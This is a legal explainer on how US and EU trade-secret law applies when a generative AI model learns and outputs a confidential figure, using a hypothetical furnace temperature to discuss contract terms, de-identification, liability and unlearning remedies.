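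### Which contract terms count?

These conditions are the closest thing the manufacturer has to a judge's checklist, but they come from an order about evidence and don't define "reasonable measures" under the Act. Four kinds of terms matter most.

Under *Monsanto*, a duty of confidence matters most because it obliges the AI provider to protect what employees type. *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), a post on the legal blog Written Description, reports that OpenAI's enterprise terms contain such a duty but its terms for ordinary ChatGPT users don't.

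A ban on training keeps the temperature out of later models, so other customers can't extract it from them. Ordinary users can also opt out of training, but that setting doesn't oblige the provider to keep their conversations secret, so the provider could still show the technician's question to a contractor.

Short retention limits the time in which somebody could steal a copy, read it or demand it in court, but it may have exceptions. IPWatchdog notes that Anthropic keeps some information to monitor abuse even under its zero-retention agreements, and that an opponent could use this to argue that a company's secrecy measures were inadequate.

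Ropes & Gray, another law firm, recommends terms that restrict human review of the conversations in the meantime and give the customer a right to audit the provider. If the staff who check for misuse owe a duty of confidence, their access is much like that of an outside engineer who has signed a non-disclosure agreement.

In April 2026, IPWatchdog called it an open question whether an enterprise licence alone is a reasonable measure. It argues that the licence resembles the non-disclosure agreements courts have long accepted, but expects courts to ask also which employees had access, what the company's policies were and whether it trained its staff. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Is Your AI Tool Quietly Destroying Your Trade Secrets?* (2026) similarly expects courts to look at what a company and its employees actually did about AI tools. Even an excellent enterprise contract would do little to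 protect the manufacturer's trade secrets if everyone on the night shift used personal accounts.

Foley Hoag's *Litigating Trade Secret Claims Focused on Generative AI* says the danger in *Trinidad* is "not universal", because business versions of chatbots often include confidentiality terms and large customers can negotiate their own. Smaller companies have less choice, but they can at least keep employees from typing the temperature into a chatbot whose terms don't protect it.

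### A promise to remove names

Suppose the technician's chatbot has no confidentiality terms, but its provider promises to de-identify conversations before training on them. The provider removes the technician's name and trains a model on the remaining question, "Why does our coating furnace drop below 1,140 °C when the door opens?" The model may have learned the temperature even though the provider kept its promise.

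The promise obliges the provider only to hide who asked, but *Monsanto* requires a duty to protect the information itself. Hiding the source is not a substitute for keeping the information secret, though a lawyer for the manufacturer might argue that de-identification is at least a partial safeguard because a figure from an unknown factory is less useful to a competitor.

De-identification can weaken a contract that protects content. If the confidentiality clause covers "customer data" but excludes data from which the provider has removed all identifying details, the provider can end its duty to keep the content confidential by removing those details. The manufacturer should look for a clause that covers everything its employees submit, whether or not it identifies anybody.

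Removing the account name can also make it harder to delete the temperature. If the manufacturer discovers the mistake and asks for deletion, the provider may no longer know which conversations came from its employees. The provider could search for the temperature instead, but the manufacturer would have to tell it the number.

### Can a model make a secret public?

Suppose a widely used chatbot has learned the temperature and outputs it to somebody who asks. On an ordinary reading, the figure doesn't become "generally known" merely because it is stored in the model's parameters, since the term refers to what people know. "Readily ascertainable" is harder to apply because it refers to what people could find out. IPWatchdog reported in April 2026 that no published decision had addressed whether a secret is readily ascertainable if somebody can obtain it by questioning a generative model.

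Whether the secret is "readily" ascertainable may depend on how much work it takes to get it from the model. If the chatbot correctly answers "What temperature does the coating bake at?" on the first try, a competitor can find the figure about as easily as in a reference book. If the model only ranks 1,140 °C fourth among 64 candidates, the competitor needs access to the model's probabilities, a list of candidates and four trial firings. It would be hard to call that "readily" ascertainable, even though the model has leaked most of the secret as measured by exposure.

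The source of the model's knowledge may also matter. If the furnace's maker publishes the rule that the alarm is set 25 degrees above the working temperature, and a public safety report gives the alarm setting, a model could calculate the secret working temperature from public documents alone. According to IPWatchdog, courts will probably treat such discoveries like any other use of public sources, so the manufacturer could lose its protection. Some commentators fear that most trade secrets will disappear this way. IPWatchdog says it is too early to tell, and mentions the contrary argument that information so easy to work out never deserved protection.

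Other technologies have shifted this boundary before. Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* notes that online maps have made some formerly hidden information easy to find. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Gershenson and Pope, 2026) suggests that companies may enter an arms race to keep their secrets from becoming readily ascertainable, and may spend too much on protection.

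The manufacturer has a stronger case if the model learned the temperature from the manufacturer's confidential emails. If the model's answer made the figure "readily ascertainable", the leak would end the manufacturer's right to sue over it. In Ropes & Gray's view, information extracted or reconstructed without authorisation may still support a claim. But a competitor who asked a public chatbot a plain question could reply that doing so was not improper.

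According to Written Description, such a competitor could be liable, depending on whether the information is still secret and whether the method was improper. A competitor who had to defeat the chatbot's safeguards would be in a weaker position than one who only had to ask. The post also cites an experiment by its author and two colleagues which suggests that judges and jurors are more likely to find misappropriation when the defendant used AI. If so, a competitor who used AI to find the temperature might be treated more harshly than one who used an equally lawful method without AI.

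An obscure leak that hardly anyone has noticed should not end the manufacturer's rights. But if any competitor can get the figure by asking, those rights will eventually end, because once competitors actually know the figure, it no longer meets either statutory test, however it got out.

### Who disclosed it?

Even if the temperature is still a trade secret, the manufacturer needs a defendant. The US Act covers a person who discloses or uses a secret without consent after obtaining it improperly, or while knowing or having reason to know that it came from a wrongful source or was subject to a duty of secrecy. A model is not a person, so the claim depends on whether its developer meets these conditions.

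| How the temperature reached the model | The manufacturer's likely position |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer trains its own model on the emails and opens it to outsiders | Weak, because it made the disclosure itself |
| An employee types it into a personal account with no confidentiality terms | Weak under *Trinidad*, though a ban that the employee broke may help |
| A provider trains on business conversations after promising not to | Strong, because the provider had a duty and knew it |
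| A developer collects the emails from a website where a thief posted them | Depends on what the developer knew or should have known |

The Act requires that a developer knew, or had reason to know, that its training data contained somebody else's secret. It doesn't require that the developer wanted to harm anyone, and in that sense Troutman Pepper Locke is right to warn that developers with such data face a claim "regardless of intent". A developer that collects billions of web pages may have no reason to suspect that one of them contains a stolen furnace temperature. But if the manufacturer sends it a letter and the model keeps giving out the figure, the developer can no longer plead ignorance. The European rule is similar and covers people who knew or "ought" to have known.

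The Act also covers secrets obtained by accident or mistake, if the recipient learns of the mistake before a "material change" of position. This might help a manufacturer that quickly notifies a provider after an employee uploads a secret. The provider could reply that it had already materially changed its position by training an expensive model on the conversation. The statute contains no guidance on how the rule applies to training.

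It also doesn't specify whether an automatic answer to a user's prompt counts as a "disclosure" by the developer. The developer chose the data, trained the model and offered it to the public, so it is hard to argue that it had no part in what the model outputs. But its employees may not have known that the figure was there. Tigar's order doesn't address training or outputs to other users, and Troutman Pepper Locke wrote in May 2026 that courts were still working out how the law applies to both. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed a trade-secret case against OpenAI in June, but that case concerned claims that OpenAI had poached a rival developer's employees and encouraged them to steal confidential information, not the output of a model.

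Misuse of trade secrets is also harder to prove when AI is involved. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* contrasts AI with older cases, such as one in which a company that had been unable to make a compact hose released one after seeing another firm's confidential designs. Outsiders could see the hose, but they can't see what a model's parameters hold, and even developers can't fully explain how their models work.

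A membership test on the technician's email can't show whether the model reveals the temperature, because the model may have learned it from the other eleven emails. To show that the secret itself leaked, the manufacturer could compare the temperature's rank under the developer's model with its rank under a similar model trained without any of the emails. If both models rank 1,140 °C first, the developer can plausibly argue that its model inferred the temperature from general knowledge of ceramics, which would be independent discovery.

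### What could a court order the developer to delete?

Under the US Act, a court can prohibit actual or threatened misappropriation and require "affirmative actions" to protect the secret. It can also award money for the owner's losses and the wrongdoer's gains, or a reasonable licence fee instead. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that amount. The Act doesn't mention trained models, but its wording is general enough for a judge to order anything from an output filter to retraining.

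The European Union directive is more specific about destruction. A court may order the wrongdoer to destroy all or part of any electronic file "containing or embodying" the secret. Copies of the twelve emails contain the temperature, and so do chat logs that quote it. The manufacturer would have to argue that the model's parameters embody it. Evidence of memorization would support this, since a model that reliably completes "The coating bakes at" with "1,140 °C" must hold the temperature in some form. But the developer can't delete the temperature from the model's file the way it could from a chat log.

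The directive also lets courts order that "infringing goods", meaning goods that significantly benefit from an unlawfully acquired, used or disclosed secret, be recalled, destroyed or altered so that they no longer infringe. A competitor's coating baked at the stolen temperature would qualify. Even if a court accepts that a model counts as goods, a general chatbot hardly benefits from knowing one furnace temperature. A model sold to ceramics firms as a process adviser might benefit a great deal, and so might a code model that had learned a trading company's secret algorithm.

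If a court wanted to remove the secret and leave the rest of the model intact, it would have to word its order carefully. An order to delete the technician's email could lead the developer to unlearn that one source while the model retained the temperature. An order to make the model behave as if it had never trained on any of the twelve emails would remove more, but related documents might still imply the temperature. The manufacturer should instead ask for an order that names the secret itself and requires tests with direct, reverse and indirect questions, and a check that the temperature doesn't stand out among the 64 candidates. After approximate unlearning, a model might pass these tests but reveal the temperature again once the developer compressed or retrained it, so the order should also cover later versions.

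For any of this, the manufacturer has to tell the court and the developer what the secret is. A vague claim can fail, as in a March 2026 ruling described by Foley Hoag. The AI company xAI couldn't block a California law on disclosing training data, partly because it had not identified any particular dataset or method that differed from its competitors'. A single temperature is easy to identify. Both laws also provide for keeping it confidential during the case. The US Act lets the owner explain its interest in secrecy in a sealed filing before a court orders disclosure. The directive forbids participants to use or disclose what they learn about the secret, even after the case ends.

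European courts must also consider whether a measure is proportionate, taking into account factors such as the value of the secret, the developer's conduct and the interests of third parties. An order to destroy a chatbot that millions of people use because of one furnace temperature would probably fail this test if a narrower measure worked. A developer that neither knew nor should have known about the wrongful source may be able to pay compensation instead, if the order would cause it disproportionate harm and money seems a reasonably satisfactory remedy. A US court can allow continued use in return for a licence fee only in exceptional circumstances that would make a ban unfair.

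Under the directive, a court must lift a ban on use or disclosure at the developer's request if the information stops being a trade secret for reasons that can't be traced to the developer. For example, if a former employee publishes the temperature on a ceramics forum, the developer can have the ban lifted and switch off its filter. The rule doesn't help the developer if competitors learned the temperature from its chatbot.
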